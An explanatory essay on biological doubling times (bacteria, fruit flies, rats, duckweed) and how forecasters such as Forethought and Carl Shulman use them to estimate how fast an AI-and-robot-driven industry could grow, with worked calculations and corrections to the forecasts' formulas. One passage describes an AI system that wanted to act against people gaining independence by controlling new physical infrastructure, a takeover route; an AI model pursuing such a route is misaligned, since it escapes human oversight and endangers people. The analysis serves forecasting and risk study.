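# Biological doubling times in forecasts of industrial explosion and AI takeover

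## What it means for industry to double

The doubling time of a growing quantity is the time it takes to become twice as large. Biologists use the term for bacteria or insects, and economists use it for output or a stock of machines. Some forecasters of the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to compare the two. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar do so in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note they label as rough. In good conditions, fruit flies can double their numbers in days, while the world's stock of factory robots most recently took six years or more to double. The argument is that if AI and robots come to do all the work that people do now, factories could close much of that gap, since a fly is also a physical thing that makes copies of itself.

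### Doubling time and growth rate

Growth rate, written r, means the proportional increase per unit of time under continuous growth. When r stays steady, the doubling time follows from it directly:

doubling time = 0.693 / r

The 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. Statistical offices usually publish the increase from one year to the next instead of r, which is the natural logarithm of one plus that increase. If a stock of machines grows by 15% a year, r is the logarithm of 1.15, or 0.140. Dividing 0.693 by 0.140 gives 4.96, so the stock doubles in about five years. Year by year, 100 machines become 115, 132, 152, 175 and 201. Dividing 0.693 by 0.15 directly gives 4.6 years. This shortcut is close enough for slow growth but badly off for fast growth.

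Something that doubles every week doubles 52 times in a year, which multiplies it by about 4.5 quadrillion. Nothing physical keeps that up. A doubling time of a week therefore describes growth between a small start and some ceiling, so it matters how long that growth lasts.

### How fast things double now

The table below applies the conversion to recent figures. The robot figures come from *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), a release by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the trade body. The electricity and solar power figures come from *Renewable energy highlights* (2026), by the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA). The figures for China come from the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). "New-energy vehicles" is the Chinese category for electric cars and plug-in hybrids.

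| What grows | Yearly increase | Doubling time at that rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| World electricity generation | 2.6% (average, 2014–2024) | 27 years | IRENA |
| China's industrial output (value added) | 5.8% (2025) | 12 years | National Bureau of Statistics of China |
| World stock of industrial robots | 9% (2025) | 8 years | IFR |
| World solar power capacity | 27% (2025) | just under 3 years | IRENA |
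| New-energy vehicles on China's roads | 40% (2025) | 2 years | National Bureau of Statistics of China |

In May 2025 Forethought put the last doubling of the robot stock at six years. A newer count of 5 million robots at the end of 2025 is more than double the number seven years earlier, so six to seven years still looks right. The next doubling will take longer if the pace of 2025 holds, partly because some new robots replace worn-out ones. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, but the stock grew by only about 420,000, or 9%, from the 4,664,000 that IFR's *World Robotics 2025 report* (2025) gave for 2024. So roughly three in ten new robots replaced old ones. IFR does not foresee a change of pace either, and forecasts that installations will grow about 7% a year, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029.

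China's industrial growth slowed a little in 2026. Xinhua's *China's high-tech manufacturing powers October industrial growth* (2026) reports 5.3% growth in industrial output for the first ten months, a rate at which output doubles in a bit over 13 years. Some branches grew much faster than this. Output of industrial robots rose 28% in 2025 and was 26% higher in October 2026 than a year earlier. At such rates, yearly production doubles in about three years. Production of crude steel and cement, which are used to build factories, fell by 4.4% and 6.9% in 2025.

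Davidson and Hadshar also name solar panels, smartphones and electric cars as goods in high demand that have doubled about every two years. World solar capacity, however, took more than two years to double most recently. It stood at 2,397 gigawatts at the end of 2025, including 514 gigawatts added that year. pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached record 511 GW in 2025, says IRENA* (2026) gives 452 gigawatts for 2024. Subtracting both years' additions leaves about 1,430 gigawatts at the end of 2023, which is more than half of the 2025 total. At 2025's percentage growth rate, the next doubling would take nearly three years.

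Electric cars come closer to the two-year figure. According to Reuters' *Growth in global electric vehicle sales expected to continue in 2026* (2026), the world fleet is nearly 80 million. The International Energy Agency's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026) reports sales above 20 million in 2025, a fifth more than in 2024. About 37 million of the 80 million cars were therefore sold in 2024 and 2025, so the fleet nearly doubled in two years. But sales have risen by about 3.5 million a year rather than by a constant percentage, so the doubling time lengthens as the fleet grows. The agency's projection of up to 510 million electric cars by 2035 implies a doubling every three and a half to four years.

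These fast cases are all single products, whose makers can draw resources from the rest of the economy. Chinese firms made 25.1% more new-energy vehicles in 2025, while China's output of all motor vehicles rose 9.8%. Much of the fast growth came from switching steel, suppliers, roads and workers from petrol cars to electric ones. An economy's industry as a whole has no such outside resources to draw on.

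### Why the industrial base does not compound today

The industrial base is all the machines, factories, mines, power plants and transport that an economy needs to make more of these things. It can grow exponentially only if the economy uses its output to build more of it. A bakery that spends none of its income on expanding stays the same size, however good its ovens are.

A small formula makes this precise. Let *a* be the value of goods that the base turns out in a year for each unit of its own value, *s* the share of those goods that goes back into plant and machinery, and *d* the fraction of the base that wears out each year. Then

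r = s × a − d

Suppose *a* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.07, which are invented but not absurd numbers. If a fifth of output is reinvested, *r* is 0.10 minus 0.07, or 0.03, and the industrial base doubles in 23 years. If all output is reinvested, *r* is 0.43 and the base doubles in about 19 months. The first case resembles the present. According to Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, people consume about four-fifths of what the American economy makes, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital.

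Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, says nobody simply raises *s* because "you cannot manufacture new workers". Extra factories would stand empty for lack of staff. In the formula, *a* stays at 0.5 only while there are enough people to run the machines. If the number of machines doubles with the same workforce, and every machine needs its own operator, half of them stand idle and *a* falls to 0.25. Wear does not fall with it if idle plant wears out as fast as the rest. On the numbers above, once the base had grown about sevenfold, its entire output would be needed to replace what wore out, and growth would stop.

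Real economies partly escape this because engineers keep finding ways for one person to do more. In China, for example, the population fell by 3.39 million in 2025, yet industrial output rose, and the National Bureau of Statistics of China reports that output per worker across the whole economy rose by 6.1%. Growth of this kind depends on how fast each worker's methods and equipment improve, so it cannot match the pace at which machines could make machines.

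Weak demand can slow industrial growth as well as a shortage of labour, and Binder's account rather plays it down. Chinese industry used only 74.4% of its capacity in 2025, and in November 2026 Xinhua quoted a government spokesman on the imbalance between strong supply and weak domestic demand. Many of those plants were short of customers rather than staff. Binder has a partial reply: bringing everyone in the world up to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so there is plenty left to want, and while an industry is building itself up, its own factories are its best customers. That seems right as far as it goes, but somebody still has to decide to reinvest the output and be able to pay for it.

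### The industrial explosion and the argument from organisms

An industrial explosion is a period of accelerating physical growth that begins when AI-directed machines can build more of themselves without human labour. Once robots can do every physical task, they can make more robots, so factories can produce their own workforce. Davidson and Hadshar describe many kinds of machine across many factories that can together copy the whole set, rather than a single robot that copies itself. Some of these machines make parts for machines that make parts for other machines.

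The word "accelerating" matters in that definition because a self-copying industry with fixed technology would grow at a constant rate, so its doubling time would not change. Using official American accounts and 2017 production methods, Binder estimates that such an industry would double roughly once a year. If robots also become cheaper to make as factories produce more of them, each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The sixth doubling then takes about eleven days, and all six together take just under two years. Physical limits must eventually stop doubling times from shrinking, and forecasters look to living things to estimate the shortest possible doubling time.

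An organism can serve in the argument as an existence proof or as a prior. An existence proof is an actual case showing that something is physically possible, however hard it may be to engineer. Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but not when aeroplanes would come or how fast they would go. A prior is the estimate or range a forecaster starts from before looking at evidence about the particular case. Someone guessing how long a new railway tunnel will take may start with how long earlier tunnels took, then adjust for the rock and the budget. A prior depends on the cases being similar, and a fly is much less obviously similar to an industry than one tunnel is to another.

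The inference itself is short:

1. Some organisms copy themselves in days.
2. Organisms are physical machines, under the same laws of physics as anything that people build.
3. So an engineered industry could approach that speed.

Nearly all the difficulty comes from the words "could approach", which could mean only that no law of physics forbids a self-copying industry that doubles in days, or that machines would actually get there if people or AI systems kept improving them. The first two lines give some support to the weaker claim. The stronger claim needs much more support, starting with a reason to think that whatever lets flies breed quickly would also work for steelworks and power stations.

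### Why the speed matters to forecasters

Doubling time matters partly because it determines how much a country gains by starting first. In Binder's example, two countries' industries both double every year, and the one that starts two years earlier has four times the production of the other. At the present pace of Chinese industry, the same lead would give the leader about 11% more production. If industry doubled every week, a one-month lead would give the leader nearly twenty times as much. This is why Forethought warns that a fast industrial explosion could quickly give the nation ahead in AI and robotics a decisive economic and military advantage.

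The other reason is that the doubling time sets how long an AI system that wanted to act against people would still depend on them. It would need them for as long as they ran the power plants and made the chips, and Davidson and Hadshar note that many routes to an AI takeover go through AI control of new physical infrastructure. An automated sector that starts at a thousandth the size of today's industry needs ten doublings to match it, which takes ten years if it doubles every year and ten weeks if it doubles every week.

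Binder worries more about governments than machines. Rulers have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and he thinks this need has kept them accountable. With an automated industry, they could do without both, much as some oil-rich states already ignore their people. He reaches this conclusion with a doubling time of about a year, so the danger does not depend on industry doubling as fast as fruit flies do.

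## How fast organisms double, and under what conditions

The gut bacterium *E. coli* can double every 20 minutes in a laboratory culture with plenty of food and oxygen. In the wild it seems to take about 15 hours. Other organisms used in forecasts about factories show a similar gap between their doubling times in a flask or bottle and outside it.

"Doubling time" in biology can also mean either the time a population takes to double in number or, as microbiologists often use it, the time a bacterium takes to split in two. The two are equal only while no cells die. In a gut that loses as many cells as it gains, E. coli can split every 15 hours and never become more numerous. *High-resolution metagenomic reconstruction of the freshwater spring bloom* reports that one group of lake bacteria doubled in number every 72 hours, but that its doubling time was 37 hours after correcting for deaths.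 The population's doubling time is the relevant one for comparison with industry, because factories also have to replace what wears out.

### Bacteria in the flask and in the wild

The fastest-growing organism known is *Vibrio natriegens*, a harmless bacterium first found in salt-marsh mud. *High-cell-density fed-batch cultivations of Vibrio natriegens* reports a doubling time of 9.4 minutes in a complex medium, a broth of biological extracts with no exact recipe. According to *Chasing bacterial chassis for metabolic engineering*, the bacterium doubles in 9.8 minutes at 37 °C in broth with sea salt, but in 15 minutes in broth with added sodium, potassium and magnesium salts. Doubling times under ten minutes come mainly from rich broths and last only for short periods, according to *Unraveling the impact of pH, sodium concentration, and medium osmolality*. *Fast-Growing Engineered Microbes*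 reports that geneticists inserted DNA throughout the bacterium's genome and screened the mutants, but found none that grew faster. This one search does not rule out other ways of speeding up its growth.

Nobody can easily time a bacterium's divisions in the wild. Gibson, Wilson and colleagues (2018), in *The distribution of bacterial doubling times in the wild*, got round this by using copying errors in DNA as a clock. They took the number of mutations that a species accumulates in a year in nature and divided it by the number it acquires per generation in the laboratory. The result is the number of generations in a year. For E. coli the two rates are 1.44 × 10⁻⁷ and 2.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ per site in the genome, which gives about 567 generations a year, or one every 15 hours. Gibson and colleagues had both rates for only five species:

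| Species | Laboratory doubling time | Estimated doubling time in the wild |
|---|---|---|
| *Vibrio cholerae* (cholera) | 40 minutes | 1.1 hours |
| *Staphylococcus aureus* | 24 minutes | 1.9 hours |
| *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* | 30 minutes | 2.3 hours |
| *Escherichia coli* | 20 minutes | 15 hours |
| *Salmonella enterica* | 30 minutes | 25 hours |

The gap ranges from less than twofold for cholera to fiftyfold for *Salmonella*. These figures are also averages over time, so a species may lie dormant for long stretches and then grow in bursts, as cholera bacteria and their relatives do.

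The method assumes that bacteria mutate as often per division in the wild as in the laboratory. Stress probably makes wild bacteria mutate more, and if so, the true times are longer than the table shows. Natural selection has the opposite effect because it removes some harmful mutations before anyone can count them. Gibson and colleagues estimate that this makes their times about 37% too long. The 15-hour estimate for *E. coli* has a standard error of nearly 8 hours. The *Pseudomonas* estimate, which comes from the lungs of cystic fibrosis patients, has better support. Another team used a different method, based on the cells' protein-making machinery, and got 1.9 to 2.4 hours.

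Gibson and colleagues also estimated a median doubling time for bacteria in the wild of 7 hours, with a plausible range of 3.4 to 14.2, compared with 3 hours in a set of more than 200 laboratory species. Under one intermediate assumption, about a tenth of species double in under an hour in the wild and about 4% take more than 100 hours. The leprosy bacterium takes 300 to 600 hours (12 to 25 days) to double in mouse footpads, longer than a bottled population of fruit flies takes.

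Forethought says some bacteria double in hours and links to the table of five species. That fits the figures for growth in the wild, but in good conditions, the standard Forethought applies to flies and rats, these bacteria double in well under an hour.

### Working through the fruit fly

Forethought estimates the fruit fly's doubling time in a footnote. At 29 °C, an egg becomes an adult in 7 days, and a female can then lay up to 100 eggs a day. Forethought calculates that one male and one female become 202 flies in 8 days, and rounds the doubling time to about a day. Going from 2 to 202 flies takes 6.7 doublings, so 1.2 days is closer.

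This counts only a single day's eggs. A female goes on laying, and her first daughters start laying before she stops. Population biologists deal with overlapping generations by using the Euler–Lotka equation, which finds the growth rate r at which a given pattern of births and deaths can continue:

sum over all ages x of [ e^(−r·x) × l(x) × m(x) ] = 1

Here x is a female's age in days, l(x) is the share of females still alive at that age, and m(x) is the number of daughters each of them produces that day. The equation counts only females because males lay no eggs. The term e^(−r·x) gives less weight to daughters born later because, in a growing population, each adds a smaller share to the total. *Threshold temperatures and thermal requirements of black soldier fly Hermetia illucens* applies the same equation to a fly that people breed in bulk.

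To apply it to Forethought's fly, suppose half of the 100 eggs are female, every egg survives, and laying starts on day 8. The sum then reduces to

50 × e^(−8r) / (1 − e^(−r)) = 1

The equation holds at r = 0.59 a day, which gives a doubling time of 0.693/0.59 = 1.2 days, so the full method agrees with the footnote. The extra eggs hardly matter because, at that growth rate, a daughter laid on day 9 counts for only 55% as much as one laid on day 8, and one laid on day 15 counts for less than 2% as much. Halving the fly's 40-day life would have little effect on the doubling time.

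Changing the inputs shows which of them matter most:

| Case | Growth rate per day | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 daughters a day from day 8 | 0.59 | 1.2 days |
| 25 daughters a day from day 8 | 0.52 | 1.3 days |
| 5 daughters a day from day 8 | 0.35 | 2.0 days |
| 50 daughters a day, but only from day 16 | 0.32 | 2.1 days |

Fruit flies multiply quickly mainly because they mature quickly. Halving the number of eggs each female lays barely slows population growth. Losing nine in every ten daughters slows it about as much as doubling the time before females start laying.

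This also makes Forethought's figure more reliable than it looks. The footnote combines the development time of flies kept at 29 °C with a maximum egg count, and flies probably do not achieve both at once. According to *Phenology of Drosophila species across a temperate growing season*, egg-laying in the laboratory peaks at about 25 °C. But even a large error in the egg count would change the doubling time by only a few hours.

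Measured populations grow somewhat more slowly than the ideal, but fruit flies and house flies still double within days when they have what they need. Fruit flies in bottles of cornmeal and molasses multiply about 17- to 19-fold a week on average across temperatures of 18, 25 and 29 °C, doubling roughly every 1.7 days, and they grow faster at the warm end of that range. The larger house fly doubles more slowly, as the equation would suggest from its generations of 24 to 30 days. *Resistance to insect growth regulators and age-stage, two-sex life table* gives doubling times of 3.7 to 5.9 days for five populations from dairies in Riyadh.

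### Rats and people

Forethought gives rats a doubling time of about six weeks, citing an Indian school textbook in a footnote. Ecology textbooks commonly give the brown rat a growth rate of about 0.015 a day, which implies a doubling time of 46 days, or six and a half weeks.

A field study allows a rough check of the textbook value. *A Two-Year Ecological Study of Norway Rats* (also called brown rats) reports an estimated 79 young a year per female in the Brazilian city of Salvador. Half of those would be daughters, or about 0.11 a day. If we assume that a female has her first litter at about 100 days old and that no rat ever dies, the Euler–Lotka equation gives r of about 0.018 a day and a doubling time of five and a half weeks, which is close to the textbook value. But two years of trapping showed no significant change in the rats' numbers between seasons, so deaths, and perhaps departures,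 must have cancelled nearly all of those births.

To measure how fast wild rats multiply, researchers need a place with far fewer rats than it could feed. Emlen, Stokes and Winsor (1948), in *The Rate of Recovery of Decimated Populations of Brown Rats in Nature*, remarked that biologists knew very little about such growth. Most field data at the time came from the yearly rise and fall of populations that were already about as large as their surroundings could support.

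Poisoning campaigns unintentionally create these conditions. In *Assessing Two Different Aerial Toxin Treatments for the Management of Invasive Rats*, one poison drop cut the density of rats at a site from about 26 per hectare to 0.5. Numbers later climbed to almost 12 per hectare and levelled off about 14 months after the drop. That is four and a half doublings, or roughly one every three months if growth was steady. But much of the growth came between January and August. If all of it did, each doubling took about seven weeks, close to the ideal rate. Some of the new rats may have come from outside the site, which would make breeding look faster than it was.

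The human population doubled in 48 years, from four billion in 1974 to eight billion in 2022. Humans could biologically double faster. If women gave birth at an average age of 28 and each had four daughters who survived, the population would quadruple every 28 years and double every 14.

### What the good conditions consist of

Biologists use the term "intrinsic rate of increase" for a population's growth rate under what *Toxic and Sublethal Effects of Commonly Used Pesticides on Neoseiulus barkeri*, a study of a predatory mite, calls "unlimited ideal environmental conditions". For laboratory fruit flies, this means a bottle with no predators, food that people have grown, milled and cooked, and someone to move the flies to a fresh bottle before they crowd or foul the old one.

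Those supplies can keep up only while the population is small. At a milligram per fly, two flies multiplying at Forethought's rate would become about 21 tonnes of flies after 40 days and more than 200 billion tonnes after 80. On Forethought's figures a female lays about 1,600 female eggs in her life, so in a population of constant size all but one of them must die early or fail to breed.

Temperature further limits the conditions for fast growth. House dust mite populations double in 11.6 days at 30 °C, their best temperature, but take 44 days at 15 °C and 97 days at 35 °C, according to *Thermal performance curves and age-stage, two-sex life table of Dermatophagoides farinae*. Outdoors, the temperature also varies. *Phenology of Drosophila species* puts the best growth of the common fruit fly in the field at 17.6 °C, well below the laboratory peak for egg-laying. In an experiment described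 in *The Mean and Variance of Environmental Temperature Interact to Determine Physiological Tolerance* (2011), swings of 5 °C either way sped up the growth of fruit fly populations when the average was 17 °C and slowed it when the average was 24 °C.

Pure cultures also exclude an organism's natural enemies. Even *Vibrio natriegens* has viruses that infect and burst its cells, and *Biological, genomic, and biogeographic characterization of two lytic phages infecting Vibrio natriegens* describes two of them.

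Organisms also differ in what they grow from. Flies, rats, E. coli and *Vibrio natriegens* all take in sugars, fats and proteins that other living things have made, and rearrange them. Plants, algae and cyanobacteria (bacteria that photosynthesise) start from light, carbon dioxide, water and dissolved minerals, so their doubling times include more of the work of turning raw materials into new organisms.

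Single-celled organisms that make their own food from light seem to double much more slowly than those that are fed. The fastest cyanobacteria and green algae double in roughly two to three hours under strong light, while *Vibrio natriegens* doubles in ten minutes in broth. Among larger organisms, the difference can disappear. The duckweed *Wolffia microscopica*, a tiny floating plant that reproduces mostly by budding, needs only light, air and mineral salts. It has doubled in 29.3 hours in the laboratory, about as fast as fruit flies on prepared food.

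Growers supply nitrate, phosphate and other nutrients in purified form, and the record-holding duckweed's growth depends strongly on the mixture. In natural bodies of water, duckweeds take about four to five days to double, according to *Duckweed (Wolffia globosa, Wolffia arrhiza, and Lemna minor) as novel therapeutic food*, which is three to four times as long as the laboratory record. Once duckweeds cover a pond, new plants shade the old ones, and growth per plant drops even if the water is rich in nutrients.

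### Size and speed

The table below puts the main organisms in order of weight. The weights are round figures for an adult or a single cell.

| Organism | Weight | Lives on | Doubling time in good conditions | In nature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vibrio natriegens* | about a trillionth of a gram | rich broth | just under 10 minutes | – |
| E. coli | about a trillionth of a gram | rich broth | 20 minutes | 15 hours between divisions |
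| Fastest cyanobacteria | about a trillionth of a gram | light, carbon dioxide, minerals | about 2 hours | – |
| Duckweed (*Wolffia*) | 0.0002 g | light, carbon dioxide, minerals | 29 hours | 4–5 days (duckweeds generally) |
| Fruit fly | 0.001 g | prepared food | 1.2 days calculated, 1.7 measured | – |
| Brown rat | 300 g | other organisms | 6–7 weeks | 7 weeks to 3 months (invasive rats after poisoning) |
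| Human | 60 kg | other organisms | 14 years (four surviving daughters per woman) | 48 years (world, to 2022) |

Larger organisms take longer to double. A common rule of thumb is that doubling time rises with roughly the fourth root of body weight, so something 10,000 times heavier should take ten times as long. The rule works surprisingly well from bacteria to rats. A fruit fly weighs about a billion times as much as an E. coli cell, and the fourth root of a billion is 178. Multiplying E. coli's 20 minutes by 178 gives two and a half days, which is the right order of magnitude for a fly, whose actual doubling time is 1.7 days. The rule predicts that a rat takes 23 times as long as a fly, or about 40 days, close to the actual 46. From the rat to a person, it predicts about six months, but people take decades because they grow up very slowly and usually have one child at a time.

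The good fit is partly due to luck or selection. *Vibrio natriegens* and *Wolffia microscopica* hold records for fast growth, and biologists took up *E. coli* and the fruit fly partly because they breed so fast. The leprosy bacterium is about as small as *E. coli* but takes around a thousand times longer to double. The rule describes the fastest organisms of a given size better than it describes typical ones.

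Chris Kempes, who studies the physics of living things at the Santa Fe Institute, explains why size slows animals' growth in *Chris Kempes on The Physical Constraints on Life & Evolution*, an interview on the podcast Complexity. Building a gram of living matter takes roughly the same energy in a bacterium as in a mammal, and so does keeping it alive. But a mammal has less power per gram as it gets larger, so upkeep takes a growing share of that power, and growth slows until it stops at adult size. Slower growth to adulthood also makes the population grow more slowly, because the doubling time depends largely on how long animals take to mature, as the fly calculation shows.

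Larger bacteria, by contrast, have more power per gram than smaller ones and grow faster. Kempes thinks the limit for bacteria is set by ribosomes, which make a cell's proteins, including those in new ribosomes. A cell that divides faster needs more ribosomes to make all its proteins in time. As its division time approaches the time a ribosome takes to copy itself, the number it needs rises steeply, until ribosomes would have to fill the entire cell. He considers it an unsolved problem why the larger cells that have a nucleus, and the animals built from them, instead slow down with size.

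## How growth forecasters use fruit flies, rats and bacteria

Forecasters who cite organisms' doubling times use them for different purposes. Carl Shulman uses robots' costs and earnings to estimate how fast machines could copy themselves, then cites organisms to show that faster copying is possible. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought also base their starting speed on economic data, but they base their top speed on flies and rats. A large error in biologists' figures for fruit flies would therefore change Forethought's top speed but not Shulman's main estimate.

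### Shulman's estimate from costs

Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel how long a set of computers, robots, factories and supporting equipment would take to duplicate itself. He started from the payback period, the time a machine needs to earn back its price. Skilled professionals in rich countries often earn $100 an hour, and an advanced AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, so a chip that could do a professional's work would pay for itself within weeks. A factory worker may earn $50,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock as well as the best workers might produce a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of output a year, so a $50,000 robot would pay for itself within months.

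Shulman warns that these financial returns will diverge from physical ones. Manufacturers price robots today on the assumption that their factories will keep making robots for years. They might use a factory for ten years and its equipment for five, and they spread the cost over the output of those years. An industry that doubles every year has to build a whole new factory for that year's production, so Shulman multiplies the capital cost by about ten. He thinks mass production, AI replacing paid human thinking, and ordinary technical progress could offset this by cutting costs tenfold or more.

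Shulman's estimate depends heavily on those savings. If we use his round numbers and treat the robot's whole price as capital cost, the $50,000 robot would cost $500,000 in an industry that doubles every year. At $300,000 of work a year, it would take 20 months to earn that back. A tenfold saving would return the price to $50,000 and cut the payback time to two months. Shulman concludes that robots would double in less than a year, and later in a matter of months. He calls the tenfold saving pretty likely, but he bases this on the kinds of saving available, not on measurements.

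Shulman expects growth to begin before robots are numerous. Robot makers produce only hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, but car makers produce more than 60 million cars, which together weigh about as much as a billion human-sized robots. AI systems could also coach unskilled workers through a phone and headset, which he thinks might raise their output five- or tenfold. An industry ten times the size of today's car industry could make ten billion robots a year. After that, human labor would hardly matter, and the doubling time would depend on the machines alone.

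### What organisms add to Shulman's estimate

Shulman first cites biology as a reason not to treat a doubling time of months as the limit. When Patel asks what biological doubling times imply, he answers, "It's possible for systems to reproduce at least this fast." Some bacteria divide every 20 or 60 minutes, he says, but only with abundant food in ideal conditions, whereas an industry would have to build the solar panels or other equipment that supplies its energy. Cyanobacteria power themselves, and he says the fastest can double in a day, a cautious figure, since the laboratory record is nearer two hours. Fruit flies can have hundreds of offspring in a few weeks and also grow brains, but nobody can copy an AI system into a fly's brain as they can onto a chip.

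Shulman also points out that humanity uses less than a thousandth of the energy that Earth could shed as waste heat, which leaves industry room for about ten doublings. He thinks industry could use up this room within a year if it copied itself as fast as flies do. That would require a doubling about every five weeks. Fruit flies in bottles double in 1.7 days, and at that rate ten doublings would take 17 days. At a rat's six and a half weeks they would take 15 months, slightly longer than the year he gives. If each doubling took three months, in line with his estimate from costs, they would take two and a half years.

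Patel also asked about Eric Drexler's proposal for nanotechnology, in which molecular machines would use artificial chemistry to build things, including copies of themselves. Shulman bets that people could eventually go beyond biology in some important ways, but he prefers not to rely on Drexler's machines because he thinks he can reach many of the same conclusions from premises that more people accept.

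The introduction to 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, a podcast interview from June 2024, relies more heavily on organisms. The editors write that the machine economy might copy all its components every few months, and that this "could be a conservative estimate" because some complex organisms copy themselves in days. Organisms show that such fast copying is possible, but to call the estimate conservative, one must also expect engineers to come close to what organisms do. The host, Rob Wiblin, asked Shulman whether self-replicating organisms are a good comparison for self-replicating machines at all.

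In the same interview Shulman uses living things to show that a thinking, working body can run on little power. They give stronger support here, because every living person is an example. A human brain runs on 20 watts and a human body on about 100. If people captured 5% or 10% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, there would be about a million watts for each person, enough to power 10,000 robots as efficient as human bodies.

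### Forethought's starting speed

Davidson and Hadshar expect an industrial explosion to pass through three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers. Forethought estimates that this would give a one-time gain of about tenfold in physical output, with a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run firms and another doubling from office workers who move to manual jobs. In the second stage, robots replace the workers. In the third, nanotechnology, very small machines build things.

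They estimate the starting speed of the second stage in two ways. One compares what factories produce with what they are worth. Their printed formula, however, is upside down. It divides a factory's yearly value added (the value of its output minus what it buys in) by the value of its physical capital. By their own example, a $1 billion factory that produces $0.5 billion of value a year needs two years to double, but the printed formula gives half a year. The right way up, it reads

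doubling time = value of physical capital / value added per year

American manufacturing produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. Dividing the capital by the annual output gives 2.1 years. (Davidson and Hadshar write "billion" instead of "trillion" for both figures, which doesn't change the ratio.)

The simple division treats every new machine as idle until the whole copy is complete. If each new machine went to work immediately, *r* would be 2.6 divided by 5.4, or 0.48, and the stock would double in 17 months. If each new factory took a year to build before it produced anything, the doubling time would return to about two years, so the simple division is a fair approximation.

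Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the figure to a year or less. The calculation leaves out labour, which makes up very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital, but they think that running factories day and night would more than compensate. They also think that superhuman AI management could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four.

Their other estimate, to which they give less weight, resembles Shulman's. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours at twice the productivity does $240,000 of work a year and costs about $100,000, so it pays for itself in five months. (They invert this formula too, printing it as wage divided by cost.) They then make Shulman's correction for the cost of building new factories instead of renting space in old ones, and add a penalty for building quickly, which together raise the doubling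 time to between one and two years. Removing the cost of human thinking might halve it.

Both methods therefore give an estimate of about a year. In the note's main text, the first doublings likewise take "on the order of a year", but in the appendix the conclusion is a few years.

### Experience curves

To estimate how the doubling time would shrink from there, Davidson and Hadshar use experience curves, which show how a product's unit cost falls as makers produce more of it. If robots become twice as easy to make, the same machines can turn out twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. The forecast then needs one number: how many times production must double before cost halves. Forethought has no trustworthy figure for robots and collects figures for other sectors:

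| Sector | Doublings needed to halve cost |
|---|---|
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots (ARK Invest, no raw data) | 1 |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2–5 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Farming | 2–10 |
| Chemicals | 1–10 |

Davidson and Hadshar settle on one to five doublings. The rows for chips, farming and the whole economy count doublings of research spending rather than units made. These rows can stand in for experience curves only if research on robots doubles whenever the number of robots does, which Davidson and Hadshar think is roughly reasonable.

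Three sectors in the table run up to ten doublings, well outside the chosen range. Averaging understates the effect of a slow sector. If half the cost of a copy came from things that never got cheaper, such as buildings or power stations, free robots would only halve the doubling time, from a year to six months. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that a type of capital with a less favourable curve could hold back everything else unless something could replace it.

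### Flies and rats as the top speed

An experience curve sets no limit on how fast an industry can grow. If an industry's doubling time starts at one year and halves after every third doubling, the industry grows infinitely large within six years. Davidson and Hadshar therefore need a maximum growth rate, which they take from the doubling times of organisms.

Davidson and Hadshar set bacteria aside as too simple to build up to the complex machines that a modern economy needs. They look for the fastest-breeding animals with brains, which might manage more sophisticated behaviour. Fruit flies double in days in good conditions, which Forethought calls a proof of concept. Flies may be too weak and too limited mentally to rebuild an economy, so Davidson and Hadshar also use rats, which double in about six weeks, as a more conservative case. From these two animals they estimate that robots could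 double in days or weeks at the fastest. Critics dispute whether an organism can set such a limit.

The flies therefore serve as a prior as well as an existence proof, because they also tell the forecaster where the acceleration ends.

### The check against Earth's capacity

Davidson and Hadshar roughly estimate that robot production could grow a billionfold before it ran out of energy. This answers the possible objection that Earth would fill up with robots before the technology became good enough for such speeds. Sunlight reaches Earth at 2 × 10¹⁷ watts. Five per cent of that could power 10¹⁴ humanoid robots at 100 watts each, which is about 12,000 per person and close to Shulman's figure. Manufacturers had made fewer than 10⁵ humanoid robots when Davidson and Hadshar wrote.

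The doubling time at the end of that growth follows from the experience curve. If the industry grows by a factor *S*, and the growth rate doubles after every *k* doublings, then

final doubling time = starting doubling time × S^(−1/k)

With a one-year start and *S* at a billion, this gives:

| Doublings before the growth rate doubles (*k*) | Forethought's result | Exact value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | a few days | 5.8 days |
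| 3 | a few hours | 9 hours |
| 1 | under a second | 0.03 seconds |

No factory will build a copy of itself in 0.03 seconds, so the last row cannot be a forecast. The calculation does answer the sceptic's objection, because even the slowest curve in the chosen range eventually reaches doubling times of days. But it gives no separate support to the biological figure, since an experience curve continues past a fly's doubling time as it would past any other.

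The answer also depends on counting from 10⁵ humanoid robots. Humanity already uses about 10¹³ watts, a thousandth of the calculation's limit of 10¹⁶, so industry as a whole has room for about ten doublings, not thirty. After ten doublings from a one-year start, the doubling time would be three months if *k* is 5, five weeks if *k* is 3 and under nine hours if *k* is 1, and only the last of these is as short as a fruit fly population's.

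The right count of remaining doublings depends on the product. Makers have produced so few humanoid robots that production can double many times while the total is still small. Steel and electricity are old, large industries with far fewer doublings left. Davidson and Hadshar say in a footnote that the closer to Earth's capacity an industrial explosion starts, the lower its top speed will be.

### Working through the trajectory

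In a simple model of the forecast, an industry starts by doubling once a year and grows twice as fast after every third doubling. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, the next three take nine months, and so on. After 18 doublings, which take 5.9 years, the industry is 262,000 times its original size, and its next doubling takes 5.7 days. If it started with 100,000 robots, it would have about 26 billion after those 18 doublings, or roughly three for each person.

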